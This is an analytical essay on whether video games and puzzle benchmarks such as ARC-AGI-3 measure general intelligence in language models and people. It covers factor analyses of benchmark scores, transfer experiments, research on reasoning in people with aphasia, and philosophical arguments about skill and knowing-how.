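Some games, especially "brain games", closely resemble intelligence tests, which might explain the result. To test this, Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues (*Intelligence and video games*, 2019) had 134 people play ten games of different genres, including Space Invaders, Splatoon and Rail Maze. The general factor for the games correlated with g at 0.79, so each factor accounts for about 62% of the variation in the other. Quiroga and colleagues concluded that games other than brain games can also measure intelligence about as well as standard tests do.

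*The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* combines much more evidence, 807 correlations from 52 samples with more than 6,000 adults, and finds a lower average correlation of 0.30, which means that game and test scores share about 9% of their variation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Quiroga's team compared general factors, which leave out whatever is specific to a single game or test, while most of the combined studies compared cruder scores. For example, if a typical game correlates at 0.5 with the general game factor, a typical test correlates at 0.7 with g, and the two factors correlate at 0.79, then that game and that test will correlate at only 0.5 × 0.79 × 0.7, or about 0.28.

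If this explanation is right, the relationship should be stronger in studies that used several ability tests, and it was. It should also be stronger for broader sets of games, but the analysis found no convincing evidence of that. So part of the difference may come from which games the researchers chose.

Speed of learning may matter as well as final skill. *The Measurement of Intelligence in the XXI Century using Video Games* studied 47 young people who played the puzzle adventure Professor Layton and the Curious Village for up to 15 hours. The more intelligent players finished about 0.9 standard deviations sooner. For people, then, general ability can be judged fairly well from results on a varied set of games, but only poorly from a score on one game.

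### A general factor in model scores

Several researchers have repeated Spearman's calculation with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that one factor explained 65.6% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, though up to three factors explained more than chance would. Krakauer found the highest share, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

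These shares are higher than those for people, which could suggest that a single test is even more informative about a model than about a person. A small part of the difference is due to the number of tests. By the formula above, tests that correlate at 0.4 give a share of 46% if there are ten but 52% if there are five.

A bigger problem is that scores on unrelated tasks can rise together over time. Suppose a model from 2023 scores 30 in mathematics and 40 in history, one from 2024 scores 50 and 55, and one from 2025 scores 70 and 70. The scores in the two subjects correlate perfectly. But the developers may have raised the mathematics scores with practice problems and the history scores with more books, in which case the two skills are unrelated. Psychologists rarely face this problem because they test people of the same generation.

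To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that did well for their release date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others, so progress over time doesn't explain the whole pattern.

The explanation for the rest is unclear. Language models learn from largely the same internet text, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. A company with more money can also improve its model in every subject at once. Any of these could produce a strong general factor even if the models have no general ability.

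Krakauer also subtracted the general factor. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, but most other pairs became negatively correlated. The negative correlations are expected. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, the subtraction forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and the observed average was −0.24. The two positive correlations are more interesting because they suggest that a model can be strong at long, difficult reasoning without being equally strong at routine procedures.

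The general factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models specifically to reason. The second figure comes from four models, and Krakauer warns that it can't establish the change. If the change is real, a model's score on one benchmark now predicts its scores on the others less well.

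Ilić and Gignac doubted from the start that their factor was intelligence. According to Krakauer's summary, they found that it mostly reflected accumulated knowledge, with little evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and proposed calling it "achievement". Testers use new games to measure the reasoning that question-and-answer benchmarks miss. So a strong factor among those benchmarks doesn't show whether game scores would correlate with it.

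### Uneven ability and construct validity

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks we can infer less from an AI system's test results than from a person's. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. In one of her examples, Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. One problem says that Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, but every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

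Mitchell's point is consistent with the factor analyses, because a general factor concerns how models rank against each other, while Mitchell's point concerns the level each model reaches. Suppose one model solves 95% of the plain problems and 60% of those with irrelevant remarks, while another solves 80% and 45%. The first model is ahead on both sets, but both models lose 35 percentage points over a remark that most people would ignore.

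Claims about artificial general intelligence are usually about levels of performance. One might argue that because a model plays new games as well as people do, it also handles other new tasks as well as people do. That inference holds only if the two levels rise together, which no correlation among models can establish.

Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often measured the malignant lesions. Its accuracy was therefore not a measure of skill at recognising cancer. She adds that tests for people come with unstated assumptions, for instance that the test-taker has not memorised thousands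 of books.

New games depend less on that assumption than exams do, but their construct validity still needs separate evidence, such as agreement between game scores and other measures of the same ability.

### From one game to another, and to other benchmarks

If game scores measure something general, a model that does well at one game should at least tend to do well at others. Li and colleagues found mixed results on arcade-style games. Their broadest test, which also had the weakest results, gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 540 levels of 118 games. It never won 477 of the levels, though it won one game at every attempt. When the researchers compared six models on six games, different models did well at different games. OpenAI's o3-mini was relatively strong at the action games Aliens and Zelda, while DeepSeek-R1 stood out in Escape and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing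 boxes, and won about half its attempts at each.

These models are now old, and the standard set-up gave them no memory of earlier moves, though Li and colleagues found that adding a short history brought no significant improvement. The uneven results are still a reason not to draw conclusions from one or two games.

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison between games and other tests. It used six well-known games: Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. Without help, 60% of the runs by models that can take images beat random play. A harness that described the screen in words and kept notes raised that share to 86.7%. The scores separated the models clearly enough to compare with results on other tests only when the models used the harness.

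Hu and colleagues ranked eight models on each game and on 20 existing benchmarks. Models that were good at Sokoban were usually good at mathematics and programming. Those that did well at Ace Attorney tended to do well on language tests, and those that did well at Tetris and 2048 tended to do well on pattern-recognition puzzles. They conclude that each game combines abilities that other benchmarks test separately.

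They also tried to predict the rankings in each game from scores in five subjects. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048 and 0.30 for Super Mario Bros. The Sokoban result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted a formula with six adjustable numbers, one for each subject and a constant, to just eight models. Such a formula can match eight results quite well by chance. A better test would be to predict the rankings of models that weren't used to fit the formula.

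*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) likewise reports that how closely game scores track other abilities depends heavily on which scores one compares. Scores on a single game, Private/Shared, had correlations with tests of different mental abilities that ranged from −0.04 to 0.98.

### What practice at a game improves

Correlations among finished models do not show whether an ability that helps in a game also helps elsewhere. Training a model on a game and then testing it on other tasks is more informative, because the researchers change only the training. Hu and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on an easy form of Sokoban and another on an easy form of Tetris. They did not train either copy on the other tasks in the table.

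| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, described in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Stacking blocks, one-dimensional version | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Stacking blocks, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
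| Finding products in a simulated online shop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School arithmetic, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Practice at Sokoban nearly doubled the score on the easiest form of Tetris and helped the model find products in the online shop. It did nothing for arithmetic, where there was little room for improvement, and the model got worse at database queries.

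Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better spatial reasoning and planning. But stacking blocks takes planning however the task is presented, and the training barely changed the score when the task was described in text. Some of the gains may therefore come from the model learning to read layouts more than to plan. That wouldn't explain the gain in the online shop, which may come from the model learning to act step by step and respond to results.

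The experiment therefore supports a limited form of the fourth premise. Skills learned from a game can carry over to tasks that share something with it, including a few that look quite different, but learning the game can also leave other abilities unchanged or harm them. The experiment used only one small model and two simplified games, so it can't show how much of what a much larger model learned would carry over.

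### A sample of everything people play

If a set of games fairly represented everything people need to be able to do, the average result would be informative even if results on one game didn't predict results on any other. Similarly, a poll of a representative sample can show how a country will vote even if the voters don't agree with one another.

Ying and colleagues make this argument using the "Multiverse of Human Games", all the games that people could create and other people could enjoy. They give more weight to games that people are more likely to make and pass on. They see games as miniatures of real activities, and cite as support the fact that many species learn through play. This set of games is much narrower than the set of environments in Legg and Hutter's formula, most of which people wouldn't want to play as games.

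For a first sample, researchers collected 7,500 entries from app-store charts in 15 countries, along with popular independent games from the online store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged whether each game could be played in a few minutes, run in a web browser, produce a score and require no specialist knowledge, which ruled out poker. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote new versions of the 100 remaining games. Team members played these and asked for corrections, which took about half an hour per game.

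The researchers recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten games for two minutes each, so each game had about ten players. Seven models from 2025 played every game three times. They had the same two minutes of game time but could think for as long as they needed between steps.

Scores in different games are not comparable, so the researchers set the median human score in each game to 100:

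$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's points}}{\text{median human points}}$$

They raised any result below 1 to 1, lowered any above 10,000 to 10,000, and took the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ results. This keeps a few very high results from masking many low ones. Results of 1, 20, 25 and 200 on four games have an ordinary average of 61.5 but a geometric mean of 17.8.

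The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. On 30% to 40% of the games, models scored under 1% of the human median. On most of the rest they scored 10% to 30% of it, and they beat the typical person at a few easy games.

The overall figure depends partly on the rule for very low scores. Suppose a model scores 0 on 35 games and 25 on each of the other 65. Its geometric mean is 8.1 when the lowest scores are raised to 1, as the researchers did, but it would be 3.6 if they had raised them to 0.1. Separate results for the two groups of games describe the models better than the single percentage does.

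Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games, because 45 of the games are played in real time and slow reactions could have lowered the models' scores. The models scored between 5.9% and 8.2% on the games that need little coordination, about the same as overall. In a game about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 repeatedly tried to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake early on but soon stopped. In a game like Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, or away from the target.

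Models have improved since then. Claude Opus 4.6, using the programming tool Claude Code, scored 12.46% on the ten public games, about twice the 5.91% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in the standard harness. Both the model and the software had changed, so we can't tell which caused the improvement. ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose during 2026, which is another reason not to assume that 8.5% describes current models.

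### How representative the sample is

The argument is about all human games, but the evidence comes from 100 short ones. A two-minute game cannot test whether a player can follow a plan for a week or keep a friend's trust. Ying and colleagues found that the main demand was coordination in 39 of the games and visual processing in 17, but planning in only four, social reasoning in one and memory in none. They say that stories, simulations and real-time strategy games are under-represented and that they plan to add more.

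More games would not remove every gap. People play what they enjoy, and a lot of important work is tedious. Someone who checks insurance claims has to stay careful through hundreds of nearly identical cases, and a game that required this would not get a rating of 4.5. The defenders could answer that enjoyable games also use the underlying abilities, such as attention and memory. But that answer again assumes that an ability shown in one setting will appear in another, and sampling was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

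The researchers also compared their ranking of the seven models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from other benchmarks, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. They grouped the games by ability as well and compared each group with a related benchmark. The correlation was 0.90 for physical reasoning and 0.82 for planning. It was lowest, at 0.66, for learning how an unfamiliar world works.

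The researchers acknowledge that these figures are preliminary because they cover only seven models. The figures also don't show that the physical-reasoning games measure physical reasoning in particular. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on almost all others, so scores on those games might have correlated just as well with scores on a history test. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that game scores correlate less with benchmarks of unrelated abilities.

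If games rank models in nearly the same order as existing benchmarks, as the correlation of 0.94 suggests, they give a buyer choosing between models little new information. Games are more useful for comparing models with people, because they revealed a large gap that exam-style benchmarks had not.

### Good at mathematics, poor at games

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to show that a model's ability on one task predicts little about its ability on another. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asked how a model that could work on the mathematician Paul Erdős's unsolved problems could score 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, with games that he had worked out in a few minutes. The same model scored over 90% on the foundation's two earlier sets of grid puzzles, so success had not carried over even between tests from the same organisation.

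The gap between the model and people was smaller than Alberto made it sound. The model's 7.8% score mainly measures how efficiently it plays, but he took it to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48% on the public games, while Alberto wrote that people reliably score above 90%. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled with OpenAI's two settings, which let it keep track of its earlier reasoning.

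That increase also suggests that mathematical ability predicted game scores badly because the games also tested memory over a long interaction. According to the ARC Prize analysis that Alberto quotes, Sol almost always worked out how a game operated and failed later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan. A mathematician can set out a problem completely at the start, and the model can then reason about it without interruption. In a game, the model receives information over hundreds of moves, and it will struggle if it forgets its own conclusions, however well it reasons.

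Julian Togelius and his colleagues had identified the same weakness. NYU reports that they think language models lack a way to accumulate and refine knowledge over extended interaction. They argue that models' strength in programming doesn't refute this, because programming is itself a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback, and models have mastered it by training on it heavily.

In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) called general video game playing the ideal testbed for research on artificial general intelligence. He and his colleagues now propose a standard under which an AI must learn a new game about as fast as a skilled person, perhaps in tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. This would test sustained learning far better than two-minute games do.

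Completing a single famous game does not meet this standard. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, which takes a person many hours, before it did so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Pokémon is well known, and players have published detailed guides to it. According to NYU, many such successes also rely on game-specific software that interprets the screen, manages memory and carries out actions.

Togelius and his colleagues also argue that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. This claim is too broad if it covers all valuable work, because a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol can be bad at new games and still useful to a mathematician. The claim is more plausible for work that requires learning an unfamiliar system by using it.

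### What else improves when game scores rise

GPT-6 Astra later scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same minimal software. If the games measure a general ability, other abilities that depend on it should have improved too. But an improvement in translation, for example, would not be enough to show that the games do measure one. Developers change many things between models, so scores may rise together, as they do in Krakauer's data, because the later model is better at most things.

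OpenAI's two settings allow a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. They raised its score on the games, but its knowledge of mathematics and its skill at short problems can hardly have changed. The same settings could well have improved its performance on long tasks outside games, such as finding a bug in a large program. The rise in game scores would therefore predict improvement on only some other tasks.

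Researchers could test the premise more strictly by stating such predictions in advance. They might list tasks in which a person has to discover how something works, such as operating unfamiliar laboratory equipment in a simulation, and tasks in which everything is known at the start, such as translating a letter. They could then compare models released at about the same time. If models with higher game scores did better only on the discovery tasks, the games would measure the ability to learn an unfamiliar system. If they did better on both kinds of task, that would favour a general factor, but the researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that these models had received more training of every kind.

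## Whether intelligence depends on language

Premise (A) of the objection, that much human intelligence does not depend on written language, is true as worded. Writing is about five thousand years old, and people made tools, planned hunts and raised children long before it. Critics of language models usually make a stronger claim, that people can think without any language at all, and infer that a machine cannot learn to think from language. A person could accept the claim and reject the inference, because people may be able to think without words while words, and especially writing, take their thinking much further, and text may record enough of that thinking for a machine to learn from.

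### Reasoning after the loss of language

The most direct evidence that people can think without language comes from those who have lost it. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can hardly produce or understand language. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, told Scientific American that researchers who test them have to give every instruction without words.

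Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., who did no better than chance at understanding spoken or written sentences. In one task, the solver has to find the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7, and 6, 8 becomes 8, 6, 8. The rule might be to copy either the last number or the second number to the front. Only a longer list, such as 8, 4, 2, can distinguish the two, so the solver has to keep testing and revising guesses. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that the patients solved these problems as well as a control group and could convey the rules with gestures or a sketch. On a standard test that asks which shape completes a pattern, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26.

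Those tasks are abstract, but people with aphasia can also reason about everyday events. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, showed people drawings of plausible events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and implausible ones, such as a criminal arresting a police officer. Two men with global aphasia could tell which events were plausible nearly as well as healthy people their age, but did very badly at matching the same drawings to sentences.

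*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many more such cases. Some people with severe aphasia can do algebra, work out causes, find their way around, and understand what another person believes. The paper concludes that language is not necessary for any form of thought that researchers have tested.

S.A. and G.S. could find a hidden rule without language, which is good evidence that language isn't necessary for doing so, even though one or two patients would be poor evidence about the average patient. But these cases can't show that a person could have learned to reason this way without language. S.A. was about 45 when an infection damaged his brain, so he had already used language for most of his life. Kean and colleagues say their results do not settle what role language plays when children learn to reason.

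### What healthy brains do during wordless problems

Brain imaging can show whether people with intact language use it when they reason. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Researchers first locate each volunteer's language areas by finding where the brain responds more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They then measure how strongly those areas respond during other tasks.

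Kean and colleagues compared two versions of each task that differed in how much reasoning they required. With the number lists, volunteers either had to find the rule themselves or were told it and only had to apply it. With logical arguments, they had to judge whether a conclusion followed. In an easy argument, the premises were that if the block is large, it is not yellow, and that the block is large. The conclusion was that it is not yellow. A harder argument kept the first premise, but the second was that the block is yellow and the conclusion was that it is not large. Because volunteers read about the same amount in both, any extra activity during the harder argument should come from the deduction.

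The language areas showed little or no extra activity in either comparison. Finding rules engaged the "multiple demand network", a set of brain areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Deduction engaged areas outside both this network and the language areas. Fedorenko and colleagues report that damage to the multiple demand network reduces fluid intelligence, the ability that new games are meant to test.

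This method shows that harder reasoning needs no extra language processing, but volunteers might still use some language in both versions, because comparing them removes whatever they have in common. Ivanova and colleagues also found that the language areas of 21 healthy volunteers were clearly active during a wordless task, judging the drawings of plausible and implausible events, though less active than when they read sentences. Perhaps people silently describe what they see. The men with global aphasia could judge the drawings too, so activity in a brain area doesn't prove that a task requires it.

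Fedorenko and colleagues also write that some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities but a nearly typical command of grammar and word meanings. So fluent language does not guarantee good reasoning in people.

### Evidence that language helps people reason

Other researchers have found that people with aphasia often reason worse. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people with aphasia and 23 without it, all of whom had had a stroke in the left half of the brain. One task was to put pictures in order to tell a story. People with aphasia earned 35% of the points on average, compared with 61% for the others. The groups did not differ significantly at matching faces or spotting what was missing from a drawing, which take less reasoning.

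Baldo and colleagues suggest that people use inner speech to keep a problem in mind while they work on it. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest instead that one stroke can damage both language areas and the nearby areas used for reasoning. The people with aphasia had, on average, more than four times as much damaged brain tissue as the comparison group. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the amount of damage, but two injuries of the same size can affect different areas. The difficulty also extended beyond reasoning. By the test's norms for age, seven of the 37 people with aphasia were significantly impaired at spotting the missing part, compared with five at ordering the pictures.

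The two sets of results are compatible if language often helps with reasoning but is not essential to it. Similarly, most people work out a restaurant bill more reliably on paper, but some can do it in their heads.

### People and animals who never had language

People who grew up without language provide better evidence about learning than people who lost it as adults. Baldo and colleagues tested a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss that went untreated until she received hearing aids at 32. She first encountered language then, and learned only a little of it. She did well on several tests of visual and spatial ability but badly on tests of reasoning, including one in which she had to arrange pictures to tell a story.

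Chelsea's results suggest that language matters for learning to reason, but she had also missed three decades of what other people learn through conversation and teaching. Her case can't separate the effect of lacking words from the effect of lacking that knowledge. Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language and who may spend years with little or no language. This harms many of their mental abilities and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics, work through chains of cause and effect, and build a rich knowledge of the world.

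People may need symbols to acquire some concepts, such as numbers. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, cites decades of research suggesting that people need a counting system to grasp what it means to have exactly four or five things. They seem to need no symbols for groups of up to three, or for the idea that one group is bigger than another. However, the symbols needn't be words. A numeral such as 9 would do, and Fedorenko and colleagues note that mathematics does not engage the brain's language areas.

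Babies and animals show that some reasoning comes before language or without it. Pothos and Widdows describe New Caledonian crows that make hooked tools to catch insects, and chimpanzees that improve a tool step by step before they use it, as if they knew what shape it should have. But Pothos and Widdows find no evidence that any animal does science. The evidence from babies is harder to interpret. Some experiments suggest they can reason by elimination before they can talk, while others find that children still fail at this at two and a half. These cases therefore can't show how far reasoning could develop without language.

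People in societies without writing provide the clearest support for premise (A) as worded, because their abilities do not depend on written language. They provide no evidence about thinking without language, since they all speak or sign. They also show a weakness in how critics use the premise, because what people know or can do without writing may still be described in text that a model learns from, as when a visitor writes down a farmer's advice about the weather or a traditional story.

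### What writing adds

Pothos and Widdows describe "communities of knowledge" in which each person relies on what others have worked out. Writing lets such a community span continents and centuries. Printed tables of the positions of stars and planets, for example, gave astronomers accurate figures to share. With these tables and the telescope, they found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained such patterns with three laws of motion.

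Someone might come across fermentation by chance, but writing can also lead people to things they could not have noticed, such as radio waves. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of the 1860s predicted these waves, which no human sense can detect, and Heinrich Hertz used the theory in the 1880s to send and receive them.

Pothos and Widdows don't think all invention works like this. Their counterexamples include wheels, textiles, metalworking and velcro. In the 1700s, John Harrison relied more on careful craftsmanship than on the science of his day to build a clock that kept accurate time at sea. They also think schools and examiners came to value writing too highly. When a boiler breaks, they write, people have tended to credit more intelligence to whoever can describe the fault and order the parts than to whoever mends it.

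Fedorenko and colleagues agree that writing and speech have extended human thought in this way. They doubt that humans would have been so successful without the culture that language passes on, and claim only that thinking itself takes place outside the brain's language areas. Watumull rejects even that claim in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself, rather than merely expressing existing ones. He bases his argument on aesthetics and linguistic theory, so it does not explain how S.A. found the hidden rules.

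For language models, the role of writing matters more than where in the brain people think. A model trained on text has access to much of what made science and scholarship possible, if they exist largely as text, but it has less access to what Harrison knew about making clocks.

### Arguments about learning to think from text

In 2022, Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, argued that models trained only on words will never understand the world as people do. LeCun was then the head of AI at Meta. The argument can be set out as follows:

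- Much of what people know does not consist of sentences.
- Language is a limited medium and conveys only part of that knowledge.
- A system trained only on language can learn only what language conveys.
- So its understanding will remain shallow.

In the words of the essay, such systems are "doomed to a shallow understanding" and "will never be much like us".

The research on aphasia supports the first step. The move from the second step to the third is the weak point, because a large collection of sentences can reveal things that none of them states, even if each conveys little. Someone who had never seen snow could read thousands of diaries, news reports and insurance claims and conclude that it is cold, slippery and heavy enough to break a roof, even if no single document mentioned all of this. Experiments are needed to determine whether text reveals enough to support good reasoning.

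Even if this reply succeeds, there might still be a reason not to call a model's intelligence human. The reader who knows snow only from documents has never felt it, and a model might reason well about the world while being quite unlike a person. That difference would not show that the model lacks intelligence.

Mahowald and colleagues, whose work Rothschild discusses, raise a different doubt. They distinguish command of linguistic form, such as grammar, from functional competence, which includes the ability to reason. People can have one without the other, so a model's fluent prose is not good evidence that it can reason. Mahowald and colleagues also document systematic failures of reasoning in models, but Rothschild points out that they do not deny that models show a good deal of competence and common sense too.

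Rothschild illustrates the difference with an imaginary system that has mastered only the form of language. When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but it doesn't answer the question. Language models usually answer such questions, and Rothschild argues that they can't have memorised all the answers because no training text could contain every question people ask.

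He then uses language models to argue that language is useful for thinking:

- Only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects.
- The best explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail, which makes reasoning manageable for a computer.
- So language can serve as a medium of thought for machines, and it may do so for people too.

To support the second step, he compares the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" with a 15-second video of the theft. The sentence takes up about 200 bits and the video about 12 million, roughly 60,000 times as many. The video contains more information, such as what the thief was wearing, but a system that only has to work out how the bicycle's owner will get home doesn't need most of it.

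Language models may also have succeeded for other reasons, such as the enormous sums companies have spent on them and the great deal of knowledge that text already contains. Rothschild acknowledges the second point, since a model, like a child, learns a language and many facts at the same time. He is also cautious about drawing conclusions about people, who see far less text than a model and have senses and inborn abilities that a model lacks. His view doesn't contradict the research on aphasia, because he claims that language makes some reasoning easier, not that reasoning is impossible without it.

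Rothschild also gives examples of what would prove him wrong. One is a system with no training on language that learns new video games as quickly as people do. Another is a system that continues videos sensibly, getting causes, numbers and people's intentions right, without help from language.

### From "thought without language" to "not learnable from language"

The research on aphasia shows that an adult can reason without using language, but this doesn't rule out a machine learning to reason from language. Chess, for example, doesn't depend on written language, since people who can't read can play it well. Yet books and databases list the moves of millions of games. These lists don't state the rules, but a learner who studied enough of them could work out how a bishop moves, and eventually what makes a move good.

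The inference confuses what a mind learns from with what it thinks in. The cases of S.A. and G.S. are evidence about what a mind thinks in, since they show that the adult brain can reason outside the language areas. A language model learns from text, but it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and its calculations needn't resemble sentences any more than a brain's activity does. Even MIT's *Separating logic and language*, an article about the study of S.A. and G.S., says that language models "convincingly simulate some kinds of human reasoning".

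To be valid, the objection needs another premise, that thinking requires something text leaves out and nobody could reconstruct from any amount of text. Premise (C) is roughly this claim, but the research on aphasia provides no evidence for it.

Experiments could test whether text lacks something that models need to learn a given ability. Researchers could choose an ability that people with global aphasia still have, such as finding a hidden rule, and train a series of models on text alone, each on more text than the last. If the models stopped improving at a low level, and a modest amount of training on pictures or practice problems then made them much better, that would be good evidence that text lacks something this ability requires. If they kept improving as the amount of text grew, that claim would look doubtful, at least for that ability.

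### What wordless grid games show

The ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle games come close to such a test, because they contain no words and require the same kind of guessing and revising as the number lists that S.A. and G.S. solved. The leading language models scored below 1% on the games in March 2026, so a critic could reasonably have said then that the models lacked an ability that people have without language.

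That argument is much harder to make now that GPT-6 Astra has used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on most levels. Evidently, a system whose training began with text can learn this kind of wordless reasoning. The result does not affect premise (A), because people may still solve the same games without using language.

The result is weaker evidence that text alone is enough, because training on images or practice problems may have supplied what text could not. Ruling this out would require testing a model trained only on text.

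Astra's success fits Rothschild's view fairly well. In 2024 he wrote that no AI system could learn a new video game as quickly as people do, and he regarded that ability as a sign of strong general reasoning. The first system to come close, at least on turn-based puzzles, was trained on language. But the rules Astra wrote in its notes look more like algebra than English, and Fedorenko and colleagues would not count such symbols as language. The games may therefore show that compact symbols in general are useful, and that ordinary language is only one example of them.

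The games also give a model exact values for each grid, an advantage it would not have in the physical world. A tennis player, for example, has to judge the path of a ball from a moving image and respond in well under a second.

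## Whether playing tennis counts as intelligence

Critics of language models use returning a serve as an example of intelligence without written language, because it takes years of practice and hardly any reading. That is premise (B) of the objection. It holds only if the return takes intelligence as well as strong legs and good eyes, and whether it does depends on the part of the return.

### The parts of a return

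A serve hit at 180 km/h would cross the 24 metres between the baselines in just under half a second if it never slowed. The air and the bounce slow it, but the receiver still has less than a second.

Suppose the server tosses the ball further to one side than usual. The receiver takes this as a sign of a wide serve and starts to lean that way before the server hits the ball. After he hits it, she predicts where it will bounce and how high it will rise. She notices him running to the net, so she chooses a low shot at his feet. Then she has to turn, swing and hit the ball.

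Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, cite a review of research on the first of these steps. Cricket batsmen face balls travelling at up to 160 km/h, and advanced players start working out the ball's path before the bowler releases it. They watch the bowler's arm and hand, mainly from when the front foot lands until the release. Novice, skilled and elite players all differ in how well they do this. Researchers have found similar differences between novices and experts in tennis and squash.

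Reading the server, predicting the ball and choosing a shot all involve drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence, as a player does in an unfamiliar puzzle game, but much faster. A tester could assess these skills separately from physical ability by stopping a film of a serve at the moment of contact and asking where the ball will land. A retired player with bad knees might do very well at this, while a young sprinter with perfect eyesight who had never watched tennis would do badly.

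The stroke itself is harder to classify. Stanley and Williamson don't count strength and speed as part of skill, since a strong man may win a boxing match despite boxing badly. But a stroke also takes control. If the ball skids off a line, a good player changes her swing partway through, while a worse player with the same muscles and eyesight does not.

Even if every part of returning a serve took intelligence, doing it would not be a sign of *general* intelligence. Chollet distinguishes skill, such as a stroke that a player has perfected over fifteen years, from intelligence, which shows in how little practice she needed or how quickly she adapts to a kind of serve she has never faced.

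### Knowing how and knowing that

In 1945 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that people exercise intelligence directly in some practical performances, with no "shadow-act" of considering rules beforehand. He was attacking what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that acting intelligently means doing "a bit of theory" first and "a bit of practice" afterwards (quoted in Kremer, 2017, *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*).

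Ryle's main argument is that the legend leads to an infinite regress. Philosophers disagree about how exactly to reconstruct it, but one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* calls the contemplation argument, runs roughly like this:

- To do anything intelligently, a person must first contemplate some relevant truth.
- Contemplating is also something that a person can do intelligently or stupidly.
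- So before contemplating intelligently, the person would have to contemplate something else, and so on without end.

If the legend were true, nobody could ever return a serve intelligently. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't be defined as knowing that certain things are true.

Stanley and Williamson reject the first step. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, who leaves a room by turning the doorknob and pushing. He acts on his knowledge that this opens the door, without putting that knowledge into words, even silently. So people can act on their knowledge of a fact without first contemplating it.

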